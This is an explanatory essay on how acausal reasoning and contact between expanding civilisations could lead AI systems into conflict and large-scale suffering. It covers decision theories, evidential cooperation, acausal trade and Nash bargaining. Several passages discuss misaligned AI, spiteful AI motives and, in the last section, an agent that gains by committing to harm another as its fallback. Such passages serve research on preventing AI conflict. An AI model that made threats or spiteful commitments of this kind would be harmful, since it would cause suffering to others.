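# How acausal reasoning and contact with alien civilisations could lead to AI conflict and suffering

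## The two channels and the ideas they depend on

An AI system that controlled all of Earth's resources would have no rival on the planet, but it might have counterparts elsewhere in the universe. Some could be so distant that no signal would ever pass between them and Earth, so the system could only reason about what they do. Others could be close enough for the system, or the civilisation that grew out of it, to meet as it spread through space. Writers on the long-term future of AI see both relationships as chances for cooperation, but also as possible sources of conflict and of suffering on a very large scale.

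*The polarity problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses the term "unipolar outcome" for a future shaped by a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Because conflict takes at least two parties, a unipolar outcome may rule out conflict on Earth, but it might not rule out conflict with aliens. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a set of research proposals, lists actors that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) might have to deal with, including humans, rival AIs on Earth, aliens in our universe, and distant aliens with whom only acausal interaction is possible.

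In an acausal interaction, agents take account of each other's choices even though no signal or physical influence can pass between them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) starts from the view that the universe is probably very large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilisations in regions that cannot affect one another. Some agents in those civilisations probably reason much as we do, which would make our choices evidence about theirs. The paper is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that agents should help distant agents achieve their goals because choosing to help is evidence that similar agents will do the same. This evidential link between agents' choices might also make failed bargains and threats possible.

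Contact requires civilisations to be close enough to meet, but it doesn't require any unusual reasoning. An expanding civilisation is one that spreads through space, either itself or through the AI system that succeeds it, and visibly changes the regions it occupies. Two of them could meet if each started within the other's reachable universe, which is the region a probe leaving now could eventually reach despite the accelerating expansion of space. The two channels can also overlap. Long before they meet, each civilisation may suspect that the other exists, model it, and commit to a policy towards it. During that time, both are in much the same position as agents who will never meet, except that their policies will eventually affect each other through ordinary cause and effect.

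### Suffering on a cosmic scale

The worst outcomes of either channel are what researchers call suffering risks, or s-risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses Althaus and Gloor's definition of them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The nearest precedent in the guide is factory farming, which killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. An s-risk would be many orders of magnitude larger, because a civilisation spread over many star systems could contain far more sentient beings than Earth ever has. Many of them might be digital minds, and philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer.

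DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by how the suffering arises. The suffering is incidental when agents cause it as a side effect of pursuing something else, for instance by forcing digital minds to do the computing work of an interstellar civilisation. It is agential when an intelligent being causes it on purpose. It is natural when no agent causes it, as when animals starve or are killed by predators on planets where no civilisation has intervened.

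Suffering caused by conflict between AI systems is agential, even if none of the systems wants suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni argues that systems that fail to compromise may, as a tactic, create things their opponents disvalue. Trying to avoid conflict could also cause incidental suffering, even if no conflict occurred. A civilisation that wanted to avoid a harmful encounter might simulate how other civilisations evolve, and a detailed enough simulation could contain generations of sentient animals living and dying under natural selection.

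DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct evidence for any of this, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. An AI system would also have a reason to avoid conflict, since conflict leaves every party worse off than a settlement would. Anyone who worries about conflict therefore has to explain why capable agents would not settle.

### AI conflict and its causes

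AI conflict is an interaction between AI systems whose outcome is worse for all of them than another outcome they could have reached. This definition follows *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Under this definition, even a trivial loss that both sides could have avoided counts as conflict, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A conquest in which the winner lost nothing would not count, however terrible for the loser, because no other available outcome would be better for the winner.

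The puzzle behind the definition comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when both sides know beforehand that fighting is costly. For example, two siblings might contest an inheritance of $100,000. Each has an even chance of winning in court and would pay $10,000 in legal fees, so going to court is worth $40,000 to each on average. Any division that gives each sibling more than $40,000 is therefore better for both. If one sibling had a 70 per cent chance of winning, both would still do better by settling, as long as that sibling received between $60,000 and $80,000. Fearon shows that under very broad conditions such a range exists for states as well. He adds that the lack of a higher authority, which would be as true of civilisations in space as it is of states, explains why nobody prevents the fighting but not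 why the parties fail to reach a bargain.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni build on Fearon's answer and name three causes.

One cause of conflict is private information, combined with a reason not to reveal it. A union cannot see how much a firm can afford to pay. The firm says it can afford little, but a rich firm would say the same, so the union calls a strike to find out, and both lose weeks of income. Between armed parties, the hidden facts are military strength and willingness to fight. Disclosing them honestly would make a settlement possible, but it might also expose a weakness that the other side could exploit.

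Another cause of conflict is the inability to commit to a peaceful settlement. Suppose the junior partner in a small firm is winning over the clients and within a year could force the senior partner out. He promises not to, and may mean it, but nothing will hold him to the promise once he has that power. So the senior partner dissolves the firm now, and both lose by it. States face the same problem when one of them is growing more powerful, and Fearon attributes preventive war to it.

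Miscoordination can cause conflict even when neither side keeps secrets or breaks promises. Suppose two drivers enter a single-track lane from opposite ends, each resolved not to reverse because they expect the other to. Each decision is reasonable given that expectation, but together they block the road. Among AI systems, the dangerous version is a pair of incompatible commitments, where each side binds itself to accept only certain settlements and to punish anything less, and no settlement is acceptable to both. Fearon's account excludes this because he assumes that the parties will coordinate on an efficient solution whenever one exists.

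Fearon's third candidate explanation was instead that some prizes cannot be divided, though he found this less convincing than his other two. Siblings who cannot split a ring can still toss a coin for it, but the loser may refuse to honour the toss. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, and the 2022 taxonomy also classes the dishonoured lottery as one.

Clifton and colleagues argue informally that their list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases. Game theorists have proved that an efficient equilibrium exists if the parties know everything relevant about each other, can bind themselves conditionally ("I will disarm if your own binding rule makes you disarm") and can settle matters by lottery. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. If no efficient equilibrium exists, at least one of those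 conditions must be missing. If one exists and the parties still fight, they have almost certainly failed to coordinate on it. One of the edge cases is an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears meeting someone who punishes cooperators.

Conflict can also occur because one party does not see it as a loss. A divorcing husband may prefer that lawyers consume the whole estate rather than see his wife receive half, in which case no settlement would suit both of them better than going to court. This is spite, which *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines as a motive to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. An agent might also be unforgiving, and prefer endless punishment of its opponent to any settlement but its favourite. Clifton and colleagues think such extremes unlikely. Milder versions matter more in their view, because an agent that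 takes some satisfaction in its opponent's losses will accept fewer settlements, which makes each of the other causes of conflict more likely to prevent agreement.

Clifton and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that greater intelligence would remove these problems, even though AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them or jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Some of these reasons concern the early rivalry between AI systems on Earth, when time is short and such tools may not exist yet, so they would not apply to a system that already ruled the planet. Limits on computation would still affect that system in space. A far-future civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that only a simulation requiring a lot of computation would reveal it, and its opponent might be unable to verify that the information was genuine. Incompatible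 commitments are even harder to remove, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to. Agents without contact are in a still worse position, because they cannot exchange copies, messages or treaties.

### Three rules for choosing

How agents without contact behave depends on their decision theory. The taxonomy of causes holds whichever theory they follow, according to Clifton and colleagues, but some theories avoid conflict more often than others. A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows the difference. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it and move the two far apart. Suppose, with illustrative sums, that each must either send $10 to the other (cooperate) or take $1 for itself (defect).

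| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The system cooperates | System $10, copy $10 | System $0, copy $11 |
| The system defects | System $11, copy $0 | System $1, copy $1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. The system cannot alter the copy's choice, so a causal agent treats the probability *p* that the copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars in expectation and defecting is worth 10*p* + 1, so defecting is better by a dollar whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, and each ends up with $1 when both could have had $10. By the definition above, this is already a small AI conflict, even though it involves no private information or malice.

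Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. If the system cooperates, that is conclusive evidence that its copy does too, and the payoff is $10. If it defects, so does the copy, and the payoff is $1. An evidential agent therefore cooperates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several AI agents, treats this result as well established and says that causal reasoning ignores the evidence that functional similarity provides.

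Updateless decision theory selects the policy that would have been best to adopt beforehand, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do on each possible observation. Both copies run the same policy, so a policy of cooperating earns each copy $10 and a policy of defecting earns each $1. The updateless agent therefore cooperates, as the evidential agent does. The two kinds of agent can choose differently when they learn something before choosing. Suppose a coin toss decides which copy moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. An evidential agent that has seen its copy cooperate knows it will get $10 from that move whatever it does, so it defects to get $11 in total. The first mover foresees this and defects as well, so each gets $1. An updateless agent compares plans from before the coin toss. Cooperating in both positions is worth $10, while cooperating when first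 and defecting against a cooperator when second averages $5.50, so the agent cooperates even after it has seen the other copy cooperate.

Forethought warns that learning too much may harm agents who reason acausally, and that knowledge about distant civilisations could grow quickly if AI research accelerates. It considers updateless decision theory a partial answer that is far from successful.

### How far the copy case extends

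No civilisation on another world will be an exact copy of an AI built on Earth, so the example is of little use unless a looser resemblance is enough. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith, argues that two agents need to share only the procedure that makes the decision, which is much smaller than a whole mind. For a rough calculation from the table, let *q* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is, so that a *q* of 0.5 means no connection. An evidential agent then expects 10*q* dollars from cooperating and 11 − 10*q* from defecting, so it cooperates if *q* exceeds 0.55. If the gift is $2 instead of $10, the threshold rises to 0.75. A weak resemblance can be enough when cooperation is worth a great deal, but the agent still has to estimate *q* for agents nobody has observed.

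*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that two people in a prisoner's dilemma who know little about how the other decides should both defect, as causal reasoning recommends. The paper disputes extending the case for cooperation from exact copies to strangers, but it doesn't dispute the case for cooperating with an exact copy.

Much therefore depends on how strongly an agent's way of deciding is tied to what others do. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this precise for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller, visible sum alone. Evidential agents end up richer if an agent's decision theory entirely determines the prediction, but causal agents end up richer by the smaller sum if the theory has no effect on it. Between these extremes, the paper's payoff formula implies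 that evidential agents do better on average when being evidential rather than causal lowers the chance of an empty box by more than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. This assumes the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to leave the visible sum. The outcome for an AI system reasoning about distant civilisations depends on an analogous quantity, which no one has measured.

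The other party's decision theory matters as much as one's own. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, points out that it would be foolish to cooperate with a distant causal agent, because it would not cooperate in return, whereas two evidential agents can cooperate if each thinks it likely that they will reach the same decision. A causal agent might notice what it loses by not cooperating and rewrite itself. But a reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay points out that the rewritten agent would cooperate only where its behaviour was predicted after the rewrite, because the rewrite can affect only those predictions. It can never affect agents beyond the reach of any signal, so it gives a causal agent no reason to cooperate with them. However, Treutlein notes that some variants of causal decision theory do cooperate with a copy, as does functional decision theory, which is related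 to updateless decision theory.

### The premises of each channel

Each channel leads to suffering only if several premises are all true. These premises concern physics, how minds reason and what they want, and a number of them rest on little more than extrapolation from humans. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, which discusses Nick Bostrom's idea that the preferences of advanced civilisations might set norms for newcomers, identifies three assumptions that need better support: that aliens are rational, that they expand, and that advanced minds come to think alike. The first and third matter most for acausal reasoning without contact, and the second matters most when there is contact.

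For agents that never make contact:

1. Physics: the universe is large enough to contain civilisations that no signal from Earth can reach.
2. Similarity: some agents there reason enough like the AI system, or can model it well enough, for its choices to be informative about theirs.
3. Decision theory: the system and those agents act on such information, as evidential and updateless agents would.
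4. Values: they want different things, and they care about what happens outside their own region.
5. Game theory: they settle on incompatible compromises, or some of them make threats and carry them out.
6. Harm: what they do as a result includes suffering on a large scale.

For civilisations that meet:

1. Anthropic reasoning: expanding civilisations are common enough to have neighbours, which people must infer largely from their own existence and from a sky that looks empty.
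2. Physics: at least one neighbour is close enough to meet before cosmic expansion puts it out of reach.
3. Values: the two sides want incompatible uses of the same resources, or one of them wants to harm the other.
4. Game theory: private information, inability to commit or miscoordination prevents a settlement, or one side does not mind the cost of fighting.
5. Harm: the fighting, the threats or the preparations include suffering on a large scale.

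## How agents that can never communicate can still affect each other's choices

An AI system's choice can be evidence of what similar agents choose in regions its signals will never reach. The system can also base its choice on what it predicts an agent there will do, while that agent is predicting the system's choice. Both cases require that such agents exist, which is partly a question for cosmology.

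### Whether the universe is large enough

Nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere in the region of space from which light has had time to reach Earth, but acausal reasoning depends on what exists beyond that region. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) set out the proposal that researchers now call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and reviewed the theories on which a vast number of agents would exist.

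| Theory | Where the other agents would be | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Space continues far beyond the visible region | In our universe, too far away for any signal | Good for a much larger universe; an infinite one is an extrapolation |
| Eternal inflation | In other universes, some with different physical constants | Popular among cosmologists, but disputed and hard to test |
| Many-worlds quantum mechanics | In other branches of a universe that keeps splitting | Between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists in small polls, the latest from 2006 |
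| Cyclic cosmology | In earlier or later rounds of expansion and collapse | Speculative |
| Modal realism | In every possible world, all of them equally real | Controversial, and mainly a philosophical position |

The first theory needs the least new physics. Visible space is flat or very nearly flat, and flat space of the simplest shape is infinite. But no measurement can rule out a slight curvature, so space might still curve back on itself and be finite, though enormous. Oesterheld relies on the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 described infinite space as the simplest and most popular model.

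If intelligent life is rare enough, even a huge finite universe might contain only one civilisation. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many if each large region has at least some fixed chance of producing one. If conditions also vary at random from region to region, some of those civilisations would closely resemble ours. Many-worlds quantum mechanics produces near-copies more directly, because they split off from us all the time. But recent near-copies mostly want what we want, so we would gain little by trading with them.

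Oesterheld argues for acting as if the universe is large. Someone who thinks this only 50 per cent likely should still give the possibility most of the weight when making a choice, because the choice matters far more if it is evidence about billions of others than if it is evidence about none. He notes that this depends on what the person values. Someone who wants to raise average welfare has more influence in a small universe, and so should act as if the universe is small.

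Infinitely many agents also pose a problem, because adding up their gains cannot show that cooperation is better. If each agent gains one dollar, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains two. Oesterheld expects that a solution would preserve most conclusions reached for finite worlds. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, and concedes that a continuous range of agents and values might raise new difficulties.

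### Similar agents as evidence

The first way one agent's choice can affect another's depends on the agents being similar. Oesterheld explains it with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and may not talk to each other. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Each cares only about their own winnings. The letter says that Hofstadter chose them all because they think alike about problems of this kind.

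Defecting pays a player $5 more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an evidential agent cooperates with exact copies of itself. If the players only think alike, it should cooperate if doing so raises the number of other cooperators it expects by more than 2.5, since each one gives it $2. That means raising the probability that each of the 19 others cooperates by about 13 percentage points. With a million players, an increase of less than three in a million would justify giving up the same $5. This is why Oesterheld applies the idea to the whole universe and considers it mostly irrelevant between people on Earth.

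His example of how this would work at a distance is an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it from its own region. It can use its remaining resources to produce one more unit of its own goal, or 100 units of things that other agents value, such as art and science. Far away, an agent that cares about art has filled its region with interesting things and neglected the misery there, which it could now relieve with few resources. The first agent sees that both face the same general question of whether to help with others' goals when that takes little sacrifice. It expects agents who reason as it does to reach the same answer. If it decides to help, it has reason to think that the art-lover will too, and the suffering this would relieve matters far more to it than the unit it gives up.

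Oesterheld turns this into a rule for an idealised case. Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce either *b* units for its own goals or *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If they all help, each agent can expect to be picked *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* times and so to receive *kc* units. It should therefore help whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. The rule does not depend on how many agents defect, so free riders are no reason to stop helping.

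The agents need to know little about each other. None of them has to identify a partner or be able to repay whoever helps it. A can help B, B can help C and C can help A, because each agent's choice to help is evidence that agents like it tend to help. They do need a rough idea of what other cooperators want and some power to provide it. They must also care about what happens in regions they will never see, since an agent that cares only about its own planet gains nothing from distant help. Finally, the exchange must leave them all better off.

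Too much knowledge can destroy the effect, as when an evidential agent sees its copy move first. In Oesterheld's version, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting replies tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. The players then defect, making the predictions true, whereas updateless players would still cooperate.

This mechanism can serve harmful goals as well as good ones. Oesterheld imagines sadists playing the same game, where the prize is hours in which they may torture a victim. If their choices are linked closely enough, each does best by cooperating, and the total amount of torture goes up. Successful cooperation between distant agents could therefore increase suffering if enough of them wanted it.

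### Acausal trade

The second route relies on prediction instead of similarity. In acausal trade, an exchange between agents that have no contact, each agent acts on a model or simulation of the other. The agents might have nothing in common except the ability to predict each other's choices.

Suppose one AI system wants more art and another wants less suffering. The first infers that an agent like the second probably exists, and works out what that agent wants and how it makes decisions. It then adopts a policy of reducing suffering in its own region if and only if the second would produce art in return. The second reasons the same way about the first and adopts the matching policy. If each correctly predicts that the other will reciprocate, both do their part, even though neither can ever check that the other did.

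This route takes much more knowledge than the first. Each agent must know how the other decides well enough to predict its choices, perhaps down to its source code, and must also know that the other can predict it equally well. If only one agent could make such predictions, the other would not know about its policy, so the policy would give the other no reason to cooperate.

The predictions can also be circular. To predict whether the second system will cooperate, the first must work out what the second predicts about the first, which depends on what the first will do. Oesterheld points to a partial solution by Barasz and colleagues (2014), who studied programs that can read each other's code. Each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, instead of running the other's code, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem in logic guarantees that two such programs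 will both find the proof. The result shows that two systems can avoid the circularity when each has the other's exact code, but a civilisation could not know nearly that much about one it has never observed.

Oesterheld treats the first route as a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents are similar enough that they don't need to model each other. He therefore recommends it to humans, whereas writers on acausal trade mostly have superintelligent AI in mind. Treutlein also thinks that probably only superhuman AI could trade in this way, but he doubts that the two routes differ in principle. An agent that relies on similarity must still work out what a similar but not identical agent would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that agent does the same. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected this problem with his own doubts that ECL has practical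 implications for humans.

### How much cooperation is worth

Treutlein gives a formula for what an agent can expect if every agent follows a given plan. In slightly simplified notation, for an agent of type *t*:

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*)

- EU(*t*) is the expected utility of an agent of type *t*, where a type is a combination of values and circumstances.
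- *n* is the number of agents, each in its own region.
- *u*(*s*, *t*) is how much an agent of type *s* adds to the goals of type *t* by what it does in its own region. The first term, *u*(*t*, *t*), is therefore what the agent does for itself.
- *p*(*s* | *t*) is the probability, in the eyes of an agent of type *t*, that any given other agent is of type *s*.
- Σ means that the products are added up over all types, including *t* itself.

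If there are a million agents, the first term is one contribution against 999,999 others, and it hardly matters. For large *n* the formula becomes:

EU(*t*) ≈ (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*)

What the agent achieves in its own region no longer enters the calculation, but giving up resources to help others still sets back its goals elsewhere, because most other agents of its type will do the same in their regions. A compromise benefits type *t* only if the expected help from other types exceeds what agents of type *t* can be expected to give up. Both sides of that comparison contain the factor *n* − 1, which cancels, so once the universe is large enough, making it larger doesn't improve the bargain.

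Whether an agent has reason to compromise depends on its beliefs about who else exists. An agent certain that all others share its values expects no help from agents with different values, so it has no reason to compromise. The more likely it thinks it is that others have different values, the more it can gain from compromising, provided those others can help it.

The size of this effect shows up in an example with two types of agent. Each agent has one unit of resources and thinks that any other agent is of the other type with probability *q*. Returns follow a square root, so that the first resources spent on a goal achieve most. If every agent gives a share *x* of its resources to the other type's values, each type can expect, per agent:

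(1 − *q*) × √(1 − *x*) + *q* × √*x*

The first part comes from agents of its own type, which keep 1 − *x* for their shared goals, and the second from agents of the other type. Raising *x* is worthwhile until the extra loss in the first part equals the extra gain in the second. That happens when *x*/(1 − *x*) = (*q*/(1 − *q*))², so the best share is:

*x* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

That share gives an expected value of √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), compared with 1 − *q* if nobody cooperates. Treutlein applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing a compromise, to the same case and gets the same expressions for the share and the gain. He also considers logarithmic returns, which fall off faster. The table gives results for both kinds of returns, with resources in the logarithmic case set at a billion times the amount that yields zero utility.

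| Belief *q* that another agent is of the other type | Share given, square-root returns | Gain over no cooperation | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of *q*, because lowering *q* reduces both the number of agents available to help and the amount each gives. Armstrong noticed this effect in earlier work on acausal trade and called it a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, the gain shrinks much more slowly. The exact percentages depend on where one sets the zero of utility, but the contrast shows that the gain depends heavily on the shape of the returns, which nobody knows for an advanced civilisation.

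A rare type of agent can gain more from compromise than a common one. In another of Treutlein's examples, both types expect three quarters of agents to be of one type and a quarter to be of the other. The common type gains about 23 per cent from the compromise and the rare type about 56 per cent. The gains in the table shrink because each type believes that others resemble itself, not because of rarity.

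All these results assume that contributions from different regions add up, which would be false for an agent that cared about average welfare. They also assume that the types would agree about the probabilities before learning which type they were. Treutlein warns that the analysis might fail completely without this second assumption.

Agents miss out on these gains in the mildest kind of AI conflict, in which they simply fail to cooperate. With square-root returns and a *q* of 0.1, each type loses about 0.6 per cent. Threats, or coalitions that leave some agents out, could cause larger losses.

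### Objections to the argument

Causal decision theorists reject the argument because nothing an agent does can change a distant agent's choice. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30 per cent favoured the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and 20 per cent the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal answer. No experiment can settle the dispute. If an agent cooperates with its copy and wins $10, the result fits both theories, which disagree only about what would have happened if it had defected.

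Critics often object that reasoning from evidence gives absurd advice in medical cases. Suppose a gene makes people like chewing gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, 8 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 11 per cent of those who don't. Chewing helps both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so an evidential agent seems to have to refuse the gum. Oesterheld replies that the correlation here comes from a gene, whereas similar agents' choices are correlated because the agents reason in the same way. He adds that someone who refuses gum because of a study and a decision theory learns little about their genes, since the gene works by making people want gum. The second reply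 defends evidential reasoning in this case, but neither would persuade someone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter.

Another reply is for people who are unsure which theory is right. An agent might be 99 per cent confident in causal decision theory, but stand to lose only one unit by cooperating if that theory is correct and to gain 1,000 if the evidential theory is. On average, it gains about nine units by cooperating. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues made an argument of this kind in 2021, and Treutlein mentions it as a reason for doubters to take ECL seriously. But the argument assumes that gains can be compared across the two theories, and it implies that any theory, however unlikely, could determine an agent's decisions if the gains under that theory were large enough.

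Causal agents might also cooperate to a limited extent if many-worlds quantum mechanics is true. Oesterheld points out that such an agent could bind itself now, causing all its future copies in later branches to cooperate with each other. But those copies start out with its values, so this would do little for agents with different values. For forecasting conflict, which decision theory AI systems will follow matters more than which one is correct. Tests of current language models offer some early evidence about which one they will follow.

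People who accept evidential reasoning may still doubt that it applies to minds very unlike their own. Oesterheld answers that weak connections still matter when there are enough agents. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents have no connection with our choice, but a billion others do, and that our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by 1 percentage point. We can then expect ten million more cooperators. He argues that many small and mostly independent chances add up to a near certainty that some agents cooperate, so this is not a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward. That holds only if the chances are independent. If the doubt is whether unlike minds are connected at all, then either many of them are or none is, and having more agents doesn't reduce that doubt.

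The numbers also don't measure how closely an agent's choices are linked to those of agents with different values, compared with agents who share its values. This comparison matters in Treutlein's formula. Suppose that half of all distant agents have different values, and that an agent thinks 90 per cent of those who share its values decide as it does, but only 10 per cent of the rest do. Then only a tenth of the agents whose choices are linked to its own have different values. In the square-root example, its gain from dealing with them falls from 41 per cent to 0.6 per cent, however many agents there are.

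Oesterheld replies that a way of deciding can serve almost any goal, so agents with the same decision theory should have varied values. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't tell us how often agents with different values decide in the same way. Evidence from humans is mixed. When Hofstadter ran a version of his game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and several of the six who cooperated gave reasons unrelated to similarity between players. In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, people defected 97 per cent of the time after learning that the other player had defected and 84 per cent after learning that the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent when they didn't know. This would make sense if people treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's until they learned what the other had done, although psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. Oesterheld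 himself concludes that people who take acausal reasoning seriously are not strongly correlated with the average person.

Oesterheld thinks it implausible that the link is negative, so that our cooperating would make others more likely to defect, because learning that one agent cooperates would normally make us expect slightly more cooperation from the rest. There is also a mathematical reason why, in a large group, the average link between two agents can be strongly positive but only very slightly negative. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

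The remaining objection is that nobody knows what distant agents want, so attempts to help them may be wasted. In the square-root example with *q* at 0.5, if help achieves only half as much as it would with perfect knowledge of each other's goals, the gain drops from 41 to about 12 per cent. The loss could be worse if values are fragile, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues. He imagines a future that preserves every human value except the dislike of boredom, so one perfect experience repeats for ever.

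Oesterheld accepts that values are somewhat fragile but thinks that getting them nearly right is still worth a lot. An agent that tries to promote one civilisation's values and gets them slightly wrong may also benefit another's if the values that agents actually hold lie close together, but will help nobody if they form small, widely separated clusters. He adds that we don't know how common our own values are, and the variety on Earth gives us no reason to assume that they are typical. An agent could leave its more capable successors to find out what others want, after first making sure that those successors are willing to cooperate.

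## Why agents without contact may fail to reach a compromise

Two distant agents that both want to cooperate still have to choose the same terms. Usually many sets of terms would benefit both, and agents that cannot talk have no way to agree on one.

Treutlein illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each care about what happens in both their regions. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit either agent spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so *y* units spent on them in one region are worth √(2*y*) to him. If each agent works only for their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Both can do better if they each spend the same amount on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, because the first units spent on Bob's goals in each region achieve the most.

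Any equal amount from 1.25 to 2.5 units leaves neither Alice nor Bob worse off than before. At 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing. At 2.5, Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gains nothing. All these compromises are efficient, meaning that neither agent could get more without the other getting less, so the agents can't choose between them on grounds of efficiency.

Alice and Bob can both gain even if they choose different terms. For example, if each follows the compromise they like best, Alice spends 1.25 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 2.5 on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.25 and Bob about 3.82. But acausal trade relies on conditional policies. If Alice will help only on her terms and Bob only on his, neither helps and both lose the whole gain.

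### A focal point for agents who cannot talk

People who cannot communicate can sometimes coordinate on an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point or Schelling point. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be one. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what the two agents get from the compromise, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get at the disagreement point. Under the compromise, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice 11.31 and Bob 3.84.

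A few plausible conditions support this rule, because together they imply it. The outcome must be efficient, and it must not depend on the scale used to measure an agent's utility or on which agent we call the first. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice. Some bargaining models also support the rule. When two parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after any refusal, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the chance of a breakdown approaches zero.

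Distant agents cannot take turns making offers, so for them the argument depends mainly on the conditions. Treutlein reasons that if we look for plausible conditions and find these, similar agents elsewhere probably will too. He admits that this is an informal judgement about psychology, unsupported by game-theoretic analysis. The agents must also agree on who is taking part, what each could contribute and what would happen without a deal.

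Agents could instead use a rival rule, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. As Treutlein defines it, this solution gives each agent the same fraction of the gain it would make if everyone worked only for that agent. This gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02, so Bob has a principled reason to ask for more than the Nash solution gives him. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can give too little weight to a goal that several agents share.

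Oesterheld had suggested a different approach, in which every agent rescales everyone's utilities so that they vary equally and then maximises their sum. Treutlein shows that agents must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an efficient outcome, at least when returns diminish smoothly. But in one of his examples, Oesterheld's weights require one agent to lose 1 unit so that another can gain 3, and the first agent would do better not to take part.

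### Fallbacks and threat points

The Nash solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. In ordinary bargaining, this is whatever happens if the talks fail. Distant agents hold no talks, so it is unclear what should count as their disagreement point. The obvious candidate is the outcome in which every agent works only for its own goals. John Nash proposed another in 1953, now known as the threat point. Each side chooses what it would do without a deal, aiming to get the best deal for itself when the Nash solution is calculated from both sides' choices.

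The following table gives the payoffs in Treutlein's example, with descriptive labels added. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff, then the second agent's.

| | Second agent helps | Second agent works for itself | Second agent does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| First agent works for itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If neither agent cooperates, each gets 3. With that as the fallback, the Nash solution is for both to help, which gives each 4. Now suppose the second agent makes harming the first its fallback. Carrying out the harm would lower the second agent's payoff by 1 and the first agent's by 6. The fallback is then −3 for the first agent and 2 for the second, and the Nash solution gives them 2.5 and 4.75. The first agent gets less than the 3 it would have had if neither had cooperated, and the second gains from harm it never has to carry out.

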